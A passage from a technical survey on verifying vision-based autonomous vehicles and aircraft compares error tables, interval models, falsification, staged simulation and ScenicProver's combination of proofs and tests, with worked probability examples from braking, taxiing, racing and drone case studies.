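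TaxiNet's rule for retaking images raises the same problem. If the check rejects each image independently with probability 17.9%, ten rejections in a row occur about three times in 100 million. A dirty lens could easily make all ten images fail, so a real aircraft might abort much more often than the model predicts. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their tables assume independent test samples and a fixed image distribution.

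### Intervals and new conditions

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, dealt with two of the weaknesses of error tables, sampling error and changed conditions. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the states into cells, collect estimates in each cell, and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a Markov model with ranges in place of exact probabilities.
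2. Use PRISM to find the lowest probability of success for any probabilities within the intervals and any movement that the cells allow.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new error probabilities lie within the old intervals.

The first two steps support a nested claim, for example that with 95% confidence in the data, the system succeeds at least 90% of the time. The third step uses Bayesian statistics, first treating all error distributions as equally likely and then updating these probabilities with the new data. It returns a probability that the old model still applies, in which case the old safety bound does too.

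Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that had to reach a waypoint without hitting barriers, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. They divided the area into 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each, or 115,200 in total. In one comparison, the guaranteed success rate was only 58%, although the agent succeeded in every simulated run. In a separate test, reducing the cell width from 1 unit to half a unit raised the guarantee from 3.6% to 99.98%.

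Peper and colleagues simulated new conditions by adding a constant error to the estimates. In the original environment, the score for whether the old model still applied was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with errors of 2.45 to 3 units, the score was zero, and the agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out smaller errors because they could not establish whether the old model still applied in those cases. The test therefore shows that the score detects large errors, but not how it responds to small ones.

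The score is also too weak to support the guarantee. It is the median across all cells, which Peper and colleagues chose because a few cells with little data would otherwise pull the score close to zero. But the old safety bound carries over only if the new probabilities lie within their intervals in every cell. If each of the 576 cells independently had a 70% chance of this, the chance that all of them did would be about 10⁻⁸⁹. The median can therefore serve as a warning that conditions have changed, but not as the confidence in a safety bound.

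The method also samples the environment independently at every step, so the intervals do not account for shared errors. For the camera that misses 20 obstacles in 1,000 images, an interval with an upper limit of 3.3% gives a crash probability of at most 0.11%, but the true probability could be 2%.

In a second experiment, a car had to build up speed to climb a hill, and a network estimated its position from noisy images. Peper and colleagues proved a success probability of 99.91% from two starting states, both with the car already close to the goal and moving at or near top speed. They describe scalability as the main limitation, particularly for systems with nonlinear dynamics and controllers.

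### Searching with an idealised camera

Engineers can also use the division between perception and the rest of the system to find crashes. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, studied a braking system that uses radar for obstacles up to 30 m away and a camera with an image classifier beyond that. They searched for collisions in five steps:

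1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and find the combinations of starting speed and distance from which the car stops safely.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and find the safe combinations again.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Search the real classifier for mistakes on images that match this region.
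5. Simulate the whole system with those mistakes to see whether the car crashes.

The first two steps involve only two variables, speed and distance, instead of all possible images. The search for mistakes runs the classifier without simulating the car. Only a small set of promising cases has to be tested on the complete system.

Dreossi and colleagues explored the classifier's behavior by generating pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran AlexNet, a widely used image classifier, on 1,000 pictures spread evenly over these three variables, then fitted a simple function to the results. The function correctly predicted AlexNet's answer on 91% of 300 further pictures. In these tests, AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

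Only some of these mistakes caused collisions. When the picture was dark and showed the car in the middle of the road, the system crashed from 25 mph at 40 m, 27 mph at 45 m and 31 mph at 56 m. In three other cases in the region of uncertainty, including 28 mph at 50 m, it stopped in time despite the mistake. Moving the car to one side in the picture prevented the crash from 27 mph. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, but this made no difference because the braking system relies on radar at that distance.

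In a second experiment, a small network had to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of misclassified images, most of which led to a collision. This time they searched the complete system without the idealised classifiers.

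The region of uncertainty is reliable only if a component that is always wrong is at least as dangerous as one that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a car switches to a backup sensor when its camera has detected nothing for a second. If the camera never detects an obstacle, the car switches and stops safely. If the camera detects the obstacle briefly every half second, the car never switches and may crash. The method would exclude this case from the search. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division could also support a proof, if a verifier could cover the whole region.

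### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs | How cautious it is | If the network breaks its contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest assumption | The model is safe with any network that meets the assumption | A model of the controller and vehicle, but no images | Treats rare and common errors alike | With true states included, the modelled system can fail. A monitor can stop it |
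| Perception contract | The vehicle stays in the safe set for as long as the contract holds | A vehicle model and images with known true states | Allows for the worst estimate in the band at every step | The proof no longer applies, but the vehicle may still be safe |
| Confusion matrix | A failure probability, if errors are independent and conditions fixed | Labelled images for every state | Can be too optimistic or too pessimistic | The probability already includes measured errors, but not new ones |
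| Interval model | A lower bound on success, also assuming independent errors | Labelled images for every cell, and more for each new environment | Very cautious with large cells, but can miss shared errors | The score warns that the old bound may not apply |
| Compositional falsification | A specific run in which the simulated system fails | A simulator and a way to generate images | Gives no guarantee | Shows whether a particular mistake causes a crash |

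For a network as inaccurate as TaxiNet, the worst-case methods can support safety only through a monitor that repeatedly stops the aircraft. An error table is more informative, but it depends on timing assumptions that can't be checked from the table. For a more accurate network, a perception contract is more attractive because it allows errors to persist from one image to the next as long as they stay within the band.

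Engineers can also combine these methods. The weakest assumption identifies the errors that matter, so engineers can count how often the network violates it instead of how often a label is wrong. For the aircraft that was right of centre and pointing right, this lowers the measured error rate from 69% to 26%. Engineers can then use falsification to find which of the remaining errors cause a crash within the simulated operating conditions.

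Engineers can avoid assuming that errors are independent by treating each run as one sample and recording whether the network breaks its contract at any point. If the network keeps its contract throughout at least 99.9% of runs, and the system is safe whenever the contract holds throughout a run, then the system fails in at most 0.1% of runs, however the errors cluster within them. But this takes as many runs as testing the whole system, and longer runs give the network more chances to break its contract.

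## Splitting long runs into stages

The longer a vehicle runs, the more each simulation costs and the wider a verifier's computed bounds become. Engineers can keep each analysis short by cutting a long scenario at natural points, such as the entrance to an intersection, and analysing the stages separately. For simulation, the procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate the first stage many times and check each run against the requirement.
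2. Record the state in which each successful run ends.
3. Start the next stage from states drawn at random from that record. If several different stages can follow, start all of them from the same record.
4. Multiply the success probabilities of consecutive stages, and average over alternatives according to how likely each one is.

An approach to an intersection might succeed 98% of the time, followed by a left turn that succeeds 90% of the time or a right turn that succeeds 96% of the time. If the two turns are equally likely, the turning stage succeeds 93% of the time on average, and the whole drive succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.93, or about 91%.

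The record of end states links stages much as a contract links components, but engineers get it from simulation instead of writing it in advance. It must include everything that affects what happens next. Suppose 10% of drives take place in fog, and the car always fails both stages in fog but never fails in clear air. The true success probability is 90%. If the record includes the weather, the second stage always starts in clear air and succeeds, so the estimate is 0.9 × 1, or 90%. If the record omits the weather and the second stage samples it again, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

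### Two cars at an intersection

Yalcinkaya and colleagues used Webots, an open-source robot simulator, to apply this idea to the car-following scenario described earlier, in which a follower must stay 5 to 15 m behind a leader. Both cars aim for 40 km/h, and the leader steers along a yellow line. The first stage is approaching the intersection, and the second is driving in one of three possible directions.

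| Stage | Runs | Average steps per run | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 76 | 1,100 | 100% |
| Left turn | 187 | 657 | 91% |
| Straight on | 70 | 686 | 90% |
| Right turn | 50 | 868 | 88% |
| Stages combined | 383 | 778 | 90% |
| Whole runs, for comparison | 639 | 1,796 | 88% |

The stages took 298,000 simulator steps in total, and the whole runs took 1.15 million, 3.85 times as many. On the same processor, the staged campaign finished in a little over two hours and the whole-run campaign in six. With Halton sampling, which spreads the starting conditions more evenly than random draws, the ratio was 4.18.

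Only part of this saving comes from not repeating the approach. The staged campaign also simulated only 307 turns through the intersection, compared with 639 in the whole runs, so its estimate has a larger standard error (about 2.1 percentage points versus 1.3). Simulating enough turns to match the precision of the whole runs would reduce the saving to roughly a factor of two.

The evidence about the approach is also weaker than it looks in the table. With 76 runs and no failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the approach succeeds at least 96% of the time. Showing 99.9% would take 2,995 simulated approaches without a failure, nearly three times the computing of the whole-run campaign. The staged campaign had no such target, because each stage was simulated only until its end positions stabilised.

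The simulated turns also never start from a situation that is missing from the record. If a dangerous situation arises at the end of one approach in 200, there is a 68% chance that none of the 76 runs contains it. Simulating more turns from the same record would then never show what follows from that situation.

In a second case study, the cars first had to pass either a wall across half the road or three oil barrels. The whole-run campaign reached its limit of 100 runs before the end positions stabilised, which Yalcinkaya and colleagues report as a timeout. It took an hour and a half and gave a success probability of 69%. The staged campaign stabilised after 185 runs averaging 857 steps, took just over an hour and gave a probability of 73%.

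Despite the timeout, the whole-run estimate was about as precise as the staged one, with a standard error of about 4.6 points for each. The staged campaign simulated the approach only eight times, which shows a success rate there of at least 69% with 95% confidence. The advantage of staging was in diagnosis. It showed that the cars succeeded 63% of the time at the wall and at least 92% of the time in every other stage, so engineers would know what to repair first.

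Yalcinkaya and colleagues also used the stages to search for failures. The staged search needed about half as many simulator steps to find one, averaged over ten repetitions. A failure in a turn should count as a failure of the whole drive, because the turn starts from a state that a simulated approach reached. This holds only if the restarted simulation is in that same state.

### What the record leaves out

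Each state recorded in this study consists of six numbers that give the two cars' positions and orientations. It leaves out their speeds and anything the controllers store from earlier steps. In an unsplit run, a follower that reaches the intersection 7 m behind the leader and 2 m/s faster has one second to slow down before it breaks the 5 m limit. If the restarted simulation gives both cars the same speed, this danger does not appear in the results.

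The effect may be small here because both cars aim for the same speed. The staged and whole-run estimates differ by no more than sampling error would explain, but two estimates near 90% can agree closely even if one misses a failure that occurs once in 1,000 drives.

The method also works only for requirements that engineers can judge from one state at a time, such as a distance limit. It cannot handle a rule that the car may nearly stop once but not twice, because a near-stop during a turn violates that rule only if there was an earlier one. Yalcinkaya and colleagues noted in 2024 that handling such rules would require storing the state of the specification along with the state of the cars.

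### Rules that depend on history

Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) made that extension in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*. They turn each rule into a small finite-state machine that tracks the relevant history. For the near-stop rule, the machine has three states: no near-stop so far, one near-stop, and violated. They then evaluate the runs of each stage from every possible state of the machine.

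Suppose cars on a straight road have no near-stop in 70% of runs, one in 25% and more in 5%. At an intersection the figures are 60%, 30% and 10%. A car that arrives with no near-stop can afford one more, and a car that arrives with one can afford none. If the near-stops in the two stages are independent, the success probability is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.78.

Simply multiplying the stages' own success rates gives 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, because it overlooks cars that nearly stop once in each stage.

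The new method can also run all the stages in parallel, because each stage has its own starting distribution. Importance sampling then reweights the runs to match the states in which cars leave the previous stage. To compute the weights, Pomalapally and colleagues estimate the distributions of end states and starting states by placing a smooth bump around each recorded state and adding up the bumps. This estimation becomes harder as the number of variables grows, and reweighting can't help if cars leave one stage in states where no run of the next stage began. The method also assumes that the controller has no memory.

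Pomalapally and colleagues tested it with a neural-network driver in the MetaDrive simulator. The building blocks were a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. For each of the 28 combinations of seven routes and four rules, they compared an estimate from 1,000 runs per building block with one from 1,000 whole runs. The two estimates differed by 3.9 percentage points on average, which is more than sampling error alone would explain. The largest gap was 11.6 points, on a route with its last three stages in random order. They attribute that gap to the mismatch between end states and starting states.

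For the two safety rules, the staged estimates usually made the car look safer than it was. They were higher than the whole-run estimates in nine of the ten cases with a fixed order of stages, by up to 7.8 points. These errors are not independent, because the routes share the same simulated stages.

The results for different kinds of route are hard to compare. The car followed a rule limiting how long it may drive slowly in 67.5% of whole runs over a straight road and an intersection, and in 43.1% over a straight road, a roundabout and a curve. But it followed the rule in 91.5% of runs over a straight road followed by an intersection, a roundabout and a curve in random order. Adding stages cannot undo a violation, so the runs in random order must have used easier conditions.

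The study also measured how quickly the estimates settle. When each building block had its own 15 minutes of simulation in parallel, the staged estimates came within 2.9 points of their 1,000-run values on average, compared with 3.9 points for 15 minutes of whole runs. When both methods had the same total simulation time, the figures were 3.8 and 3.9, so splitting a single route saved almost no total simulation time. These figures don't measure accuracy, because each method is compared with its own 1,000-run values.

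The main saving comes from reusing stage runs across routes. The 4,000 stage runs covered all seven routes, which took 7,000 longer runs without splitting. Four building blocks can form 1,024 five-stage routes, and the same 4,000 runs give an estimate for each. The car-following study benefited in the same way because three directions shared one approach.

### Summaries of a stage

If a model has few enough states, engineers can replace sampled end states with exact probabilities. Watson and colleagues define a stage as a fixed number of time steps under one condition, such as 20 steps in bright light. For each starting state, their matrix *A* gives the probability of ending in each possible state without a failure, and their vector *b* gives the probability of failing during the stage. If the row vector *x* lists the probabilities of the starting states, the stage fails with probability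 *x*·*b*.

Two consecutive stages also have a summary:

(*A*₁*A*₂, *b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂).

The second part adds the probability of failing in the first stage to the probability of surviving that stage and failing in the second. The upper half of this table shows a small example from Watson and colleagues, and the lower half shows the result of running the same stage twice.

| Stages | Starting state | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Fails |
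|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One | 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Two | 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Two | 2 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

For example, a system that starts in state 1 fails within two stages with probability 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.34.

Watson and colleagues used such summaries to study how lighting affects an aircraft guided by TaxiNet. They built separate error tables from bright and dark images. For comparison, they also pooled all the images in one table, which amounts to picking new lighting at random at every time step. The next table gives the highest possible failure probability over two stages of 20 steps, if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the stated position.

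| Lighting | Start centred and pointing straight | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The pooled figure of 30.7% matches neither bright days nor dark ones, and engineers who had only that figure could not tell that the system performs much better in good light. However, the model still treats errors within each lighting condition as independent.

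A second case study used a simulated model race car from the F1Tenth competition, with a network that estimates the car's position from lidar readings. The car fails if it hits a wall or takes more than 30 steps to complete a track segment. From a good starting position, it failed in at most 6.9% of cases over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns, and never failed over four straights.

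A route consisting of a right turn, two straights and a left turn had a failure probability of up to 51.4%. With a right turn at the end instead, the probability was at most 6.0%. The first three segments therefore cause few failures, and the left turn must fail in nearly half of the cases that reach it. The earlier segments evidently leave the car in a bad position for the left turn, so a failure rate measured from good starting positions poorly predicts how often that turn fails on this route.

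Computing the TaxiNet summaries took 79.56 seconds. PRISM analysed two bright stages directly in 7.0 seconds, so using summaries is slower for one short sequence. But PRISM took 481.69 seconds for 64 bright stages. Once the summaries are computed, six matrix multiplications are enough for those 64 stages, because each one doubles the number of stages. Any other sequence of the same stages takes almost as little computation. Using summaries loses no accuracy within the model, but Watson and colleagues caution against taking the probabilities at face value, because the models greatly simplify the real systems.

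### Bounds for any number of stages

Engineers often don't know how many stages a journey will have or in what order they will come. Watson and colleagues therefore give a rule that covers every order. It needs a precondition, which is a limit on the probabilities of the starting states. For each kind of stage, the engineers must prove two things:

- If the starting probabilities satisfy the precondition, the stage fails with probability at most ε.
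- If the stage doesn't fail, the probabilities of the end states satisfy the precondition again.

Any sequence of *k* such stages then fails with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

In the two-state example, let the precondition be that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The most dangerous permitted start is 70% in state 1 and 30% in state 2. It fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, which exceeds the bound of 0.15 that Watson and colleagues give for this example. Among the cases that survive, 58% end in state 1 and 42% in state 2. If the start is instead 30% in state 1 and 70% in state 2, the surviving cases split 37% to 63%. Every other permitted start gives a split between these two, so the precondition holds again after the stage. With ε = 0.17, the rule gives a failure probability of at most 84.5% over ten stages. The exact value from the worst start is 80.2%.

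The rule fails if a stage does not restore its precondition. Suppose the system always starts in state 2, where the first stage fails with probability 10%. Using that figure for all ten stages would give a total failure probability of 65%. But some surviving runs move to state 1, so the failure probability rises to 12% in the second stage and then towards 14%. The exact total over ten stages is 77%, well above the supposed bound of 65%.

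To find a precondition, Watson and colleagues choose a value of ε and allow every starting distribution from which each kind of stage fails with probability at most ε. A solver then checks whether the precondition holds again after each stage. If it doesn't, they try a larger ε. The table shows the resulting values applied to longer journeys.

| Permitted stages | ε | Bound for 10 stages | Bound for 100 stages |
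|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, bright only | 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% |
| TaxiNet, bright and dark in any order | 0.306 | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Race car, straights only | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Race car, right turns and straights in any order | 0.13 | 75% | Almost 100% |
| Race car, all segments in any order | 0.74 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The bounds grow partly because the rule assumes the worst permitted start at every stage, but much of the growth reflects a real increase in the chance of failure. From near the centreline, two bright TaxiNet stages fail about 1% of the time. If each later pair of stages failed equally often, 100 stages would fail about 40% of the time, compared with the bound of 63%. A better proof rule could not make that system safe over 2,000 time steps. Keeping the total failure probability below 1% would require a failure probability of about 0.01% per stage.

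### Guarantees that survive repetition

The length of a run is irrelevant only if every stage is certain to succeed and restores its precondition, as with the race car on straights. Any sequence of such stages is then also certain to succeed and restore the precondition. The proof for the taxiing aircraft described earlier relies on the same principle, with a bounded position error at the end of each segment.

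*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) proves this kind of result for a simulated race car on tracks made of straights and four kinds of turn. Each kind of segment has an entry region and an exit region, which limit the car's position, speed and angle. The proof shows that the car safely reaches the exit region within a fixed time from every state in the entry region, and that every state in the exit region leads to the entry region of whichever segment comes next. Together, these results cover every track made from the five kinds of segment.

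This approach also limits how much the computed bounds widen. A verifier that follows the car around a whole track carries its approximation errors from one segment to the next. With this approach, the verifier starts each segment from a fixed entry region, so errors accumulate over one segment at most.

An entry region must be large enough that the car enters it from every earlier segment, but small enough that the controller succeeds from every point in it. Ivanov and colleagues automate the choice of regions by proposing ones that fit simulated runs and then trying to prove that they work.

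The car also has to recognise which kind of segment it is in, because it has a separate neural-network controller for each kind. Another network uses 1,081 lidar distances to select the controller. This network can make mistakes. For example, it may take a sharp turn for a straight until the corner comes within range. The proof therefore covers the complete controller, including cases in which it uses the wrong network for a while.

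*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) examines what happens when controllers do not guarantee a safe handover. In the simplest strategy it considers, each controller enforces only its own safety condition, so the next one can take over in a state that its own proof doesn't cover. If each handover independently leads to a failure with probability *p*, the expected number of safe handovers before the first failure is (1 − *p*)/*p*, or 49 when *p* is 2%. Enforcing all the safety conditions throughout avoids the problem, but sometimes no command satisfies them all. The paper proves that its own method of composing controllers prevents these failures.

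The formula for the simple strategy depends on handovers being independent. According to the paper, this is plausible when each phase has nearly settled at its target before the next begins. But if a car enters one bend while still correcting its course from the last, its failures could come in clusters.

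## Combining evidence into a system-level bound

The safety argument for the braking system mixes proofs, tests and suppliers' assurances. To get one figure for the whole car, engineers express each piece of evidence in the same form, as a lower bound *p* on the probability that a run satisfies a contract and a confidence *c* in that bound.

Vin and colleagues use this form in ScenicProver, a tool built on the Scenic language. Each kind of evidence yields the two numbers differently:

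- A proof gives *p* = 1 at any confidence, provided that Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, accepts it. A proof that Lean rejects gives *p* = 0.
- Tests give the Clopper-Pearson bound for the number of runs and failures, at whatever confidence the engineers choose.
- An assumption gives the numbers that the user types in. The tool treats a supplier's assurance as if a sound test had produced it.

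Suppose perception meets its contract in at least 95.59% of runs and the brakes meet theirs in at least 99%. In the worst case the two never fail in the same run, so their failure probabilities add up to 4.41% + 1% = 5.41%, and both contracts hold in at least 94.59% of runs. In general,

*p* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

This is the union bound, and it holds however the failures are related. If perception and brakes failed independently, the figure would be 94.63%. If the brakes failed only in runs where perception also failed, it would be 95.59%. The union bound is only slightly pessimistic for a few reliable components, but the gap can widen as components are added. For 100 components that each work in 99% of runs, the union bound gives a lower bound of zero on the success probability, while independent failures would give a success probability of 37%.

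### Independent evidence

Each bound can also be wrong, because a test campaign may happen to see too few failures. If two campaigns are independent, both bounds are correct with probability at least *c*₁ × *c*₂, the product of their confidence levels. Two bounds at 99.9% confidence therefore give a combined bound at 99.8%. ScenicProver assumes this independence for all its evidence. The assumption concerns errors in the bounds and does not require components to fail independently on the road.

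Engineers can drop the independence assumption by adding up the error allowances, which gives a confidence of *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 1. When *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both close to 1, this is only slightly lower than the *c*₁*c*₂ that independence would give.

| Pieces of evidence | Confidence in each | Combined, if independent | Combined, without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 99.8001% | 99.8% |
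| 10 | 99.9% | 99.004% | 99% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |

The cautious formula is worth using because a single simulation in ScenicProver can supply evidence for several contracts. The bounds for those contracts then come from the same sample, so their errors may not be independent.

Neither formula accounts for an error shared across tests. If the simulator makes rain too thin, every perception test run in it may give overly good results. If there is a 5% chance of a simulator fault that makes all ten bounds too high, the engineers' confidence in the combined bound cannot exceed 95%, although the formulas give 99%. Supplier assurances carry the same risk if the radar and laser makers both tested on the same dry track.

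### When splitting saves tests

Suppose a drive has ten different stages of equal length, and engineers want to show with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 0.1% of runs. If they test whole drives, they need 4,603 runs without a failure, or 46,030 stage-runs.

If the engineers certify each stage separately and then add the bounds, each stage gets a tenth of the permitted failures, 0.01%, and a tenth of the permitted error, 0.1%. That takes ln(0.001) / ln(0.9999), or 69,075, clean runs per stage and 690,750 in total, which is 15 times the cost of testing whole drives. The smaller failure allowance accounts for a factor of 10 and the stricter confidence for a factor of 1.5. For *k* stages and a permitted error of δ, the ratio is about

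*k* × ln(*k*/δ) / ln(1/δ).

It is 2.3 for two stages and 200 for a hundred, so finer splitting makes matters worse.

The waste comes from turning each stage's tests into a bound before combining them. Each bound allows for the possibility that its own campaign was lucky, and adding them allows for all ten having been lucky at once, which is far less likely. Engineers can avoid this by pooling the raw results. If stage *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that *n* runs of every stage all succeed is

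(1 − *p*₁)ⁿ × … × (1 − *p*₁₀)ⁿ ≤ exp(−*n*Σ*pᵢ*).

If the stages' failure probabilities added up to more than 0.1%, the chance that 4,606 runs of each stage would all succeed would be less than 1%. If no run fails, the tests therefore support the claim that the sum is at most 0.1%. This takes 46,060 stage-runs across the ten stages, practically the same number as testing whole drives.

Pooling also works when some runs fail. The engineers group the first run of each stage into one artificial drive, the second run of each into another, and so on. An artificial drive succeeds if all ten of its stages succeed. If the runs are independent, the Clopper-Pearson bound applies to the number of artificial drives that fail.

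| Method | Clean runs needed | Stage-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole drives | 4,603 drives | 46,030 |
| Stages certified separately | 69,075 of each stage | 690,750 |
| Stages tested separately, results pooled | 4,606 of each stage | 46,060 |
| Nine stages proved, one tested | 4,603 of the tenth stage | 4,603 |

Splitting by itself therefore saves no tests. Proof does, because the one remaining stage can use the whole allowance for failure and error.

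As with the staged simulations described earlier, tests of a stage must start from the states in which the car actually enters it, in the same proportions. This requirement can cancel the saving in the last row of the table. If the only way to get 4,603 realistic starting states is to simulate the nine proved stages 4,603 times, the total is back at 46,030 stage-runs. The engineers need a way to get these states with less simulation, which is possible if, for example, the stage always begins with the car stopped at a line. An approximate distribution can be enough. If no set of starting states is more than twice as likely in reality as in the tests, the true failure probability is at most twice the failure probability under the test distribution, and about 9,200 runs of the tenth stage are enough.

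Certifying stages separately also takes less testing than testing whole drives when the same ten stages make up more than 15 routes. Pooling the evidence takes even less testing and covers any order that uses each stage once. But the whole 0.1% could belong to a single stage, and a route that repeated that stage ten times could fail about 1% of the time. With separate certification, the same route would fail at most 0.1% of the time. Either way, reordering the stages must not produce starting states that the tests left out.

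Engineers can also run fewer new tests when they change one part. If a revision affects only the tenth stage, they can replace that stage's old runs in the pool with 4,606 new ones, whereas a new campaign would require 46,030 stage-runs. A revision to the third stage can change how the car enters the fourth, so the results for later stages may no longer apply. Replacing a camera network that operates in every stage invalidates all the tests that included the old network, so only the proofs still apply.

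### Weak merge

ScenicProver applies the union bound when it composes two components' contracts, and when it forms the conjunction or merger of two contracts for one component. Refinement leaves both numbers unchanged, because every run that satisfies the stricter contract also satisfies the looser one. Vin and colleagues add a new operation, the weak merge, which turns (*A*₁, *G*₁) and (*A*₂, *G*₂) into

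(*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂, *G*₁ ∪ *G*₂ ∪ ¬(*A*₁ ∪ *A*₂)).

The new contract applies when either assumption holds, and it promises only that one of the guarantees will hold. That would be a weak promise if the guarantees differed. The operation is useful when they are the same and only the conditions differ, for example when one contract promises an accurate distance in dry air behind a wide vehicle, and another promises it in all other conditions. The result is a promise of accurate distance in both. If a fraction *a* of runs meets the first set of conditions, the probability of success is at least

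*p* = *a* × *p*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *p*₂,

where each contract's probability refers only to runs in its own conditions.

Engineers rarely know *a* exactly. When they have a proof for the first contract, ScenicProver avoids the problem in four steps:

1. Draw a scene at random from the Scenic program.
2. If the scene meets the conditions of the proved contract, count it as a success without simulating it.
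3. Otherwise, simulate the scene and check the run.
4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound from all the scenes together.

This saves time only if the initial scene determines which conditions apply. The width of the car ahead does not change during a run, but if rain could start halfway through, the tool would have to simulate the run to find out whether it rains.

If a proof covers a fraction *a* of scenes, each simulation of the remaining scenes counts for 1/(1 − *a*) scenes. That is 1.54 scenes when the proof covers 35%, and 10 when it covers 90%. Proving the easy half of the conditions therefore helps no more than doubling the computing time would.

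### The braking study

Vin and colleagues tested the weak merge on the braking system with three sensors. In about 35% of scenes, the radar's and the laser's guarantees both apply, and a proof about the median filter shows that the output is accurate. The tool ran its simulations on the remaining 65%.

| Claim | Evidence | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety filter brakes fully when the measured distance is too short | Lean proof | 100% | 100% |
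| Full braking slows the car by a fixed amount per step | Assumed | 99% | 99.9% |
| The speedometer is correct | Assumed | 100% | 100% |
| Perception is accurate behind a wide vehicle in dry air | Proof, with both sensor guarantees assumed | 100% | 100% |
| Perception is accurate in other conditions | 3,643 valid runs, 197 failures | 93.34% | 99.9% |

Eight hours of simulation showed, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. A comparison that ignored the sensor guarantees and tested perception in all conditions gave a lower bound of 91.55%. With the guarantees, 15 minutes of simulation were enough to get a bound of 93.27%.

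For each result, ScenicProver also generates an assurance case, which is a structured argument that traces a claim about a system to its evidence. Certifiers in civil aviation and defence commonly rely on such arguments. ScenicProver formats it as a text tree listing every contract, its assumptions, and the proof, test or assumption behind it. The trees for the two bounds show that both concern the same contract, with the same assumptions about traffic and the same 99% figure for the brakes. They also contain the raw counts.

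| | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes drawn | 4,153 | 6,329 |
| Covered by proof | 0 | 2,152 |
| Simulated | 4,153 | 4,177 |
| Valid scenes counted | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Failures | 220 | 197 |
| Observed success of perception | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Some simulations were invalid because the scenario rejected them. The tool discounted the scenes covered by proof in the same proportion, about 13%.

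Of the 3.04-point difference between the two bounds, 2.55 points come from a higher observed success rate and 0.49 from a narrower margin for sampling error. The higher rate is odd because the same perception system should succeed equally often in both columns. The second campaign's valid simulations were all outside the conditions covered by proof, and perception failed in 5.4% of them. If perception never fails inside those conditions, it fails in about 3.6% of all scenes, and the first campaign should have had about 128 failures instead of 220.

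The two results contradict each other, and chance is not a plausible explanation for so large a difference. The 220 failures imply with 99.9% confidence that perception is accurate in at most 95.0% of runs, but the second campaign gives a lower bound of 95.59%.

The extra failures may occur because the simulated radar or laser sometimes breaks its guarantee in conditions where the proof assumes that it holds. To account for them, perception would have to be inaccurate in about 7.5% of runs under those conditions. The proof would then rest on a false assumption, and the bound of 94.59% would not apply to the simulated car. The sensor models might instead have changed between the campaigns, although both trees record the same scenario file. The counts don't show which explanation is correct. If the first campaign had produced 128 failures, its bound would have been about 94.4%, and the sensor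 guarantees would have added about 0.2 percentage points.

The study compares two ways of testing perception, although Vin and colleagues describe the first campaign as testing the system as a monolith. That campaign tests perception on its own, and its tree has the same structure as the other one, with a proof for the filter and an assumption for the brakes. A run counts as a failure as soon as one reading is off by more than 0.1, even if the car keeps its distance. A test of the complete car would count a run as a failure only if the car came too close, and could have produced a higher bound than either campaign.

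### The drone study

The wall-inspection drone, which a later revision of the paper adds, makes a cleaner comparison. It must stay at least 1 m away from the wall and from the floor. It estimates its position with a satellite receiver and with visual-inertial odometry, which works from camera images and motion sensors. A small program takes the lower of the two estimated clearances. Two governors, one for the wall and one for the floor, then limit the speed at which the drone may approach to

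clearance − 3.2,

in metres per second, up to a maximum of 2 towards the wall and 1.5 towards the floor. At a measured clearance of 3.2 m, the drone stops approaching.

The proofs cover flights with good satellite reception and wind within the rated limits, where both position systems should be accurate to 0.3 m and the motors should follow commands closely. Of the 3,718 scenes the tool sampled, 1,980 (53%) meet these conditions. The tool simulated the other 1,738, and the drone met its requirements in all of them.

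This gives a success probability of at least 99.81% at 99.9% confidence. By comparison, the eight-hour campaign described earlier, with 1,752 clean flights of the complete drone, gave a lower bound of 99.61%. Both assurance cases use the same contract, with the same starting clearances and the same guarantees about keeping clear and moving closer.

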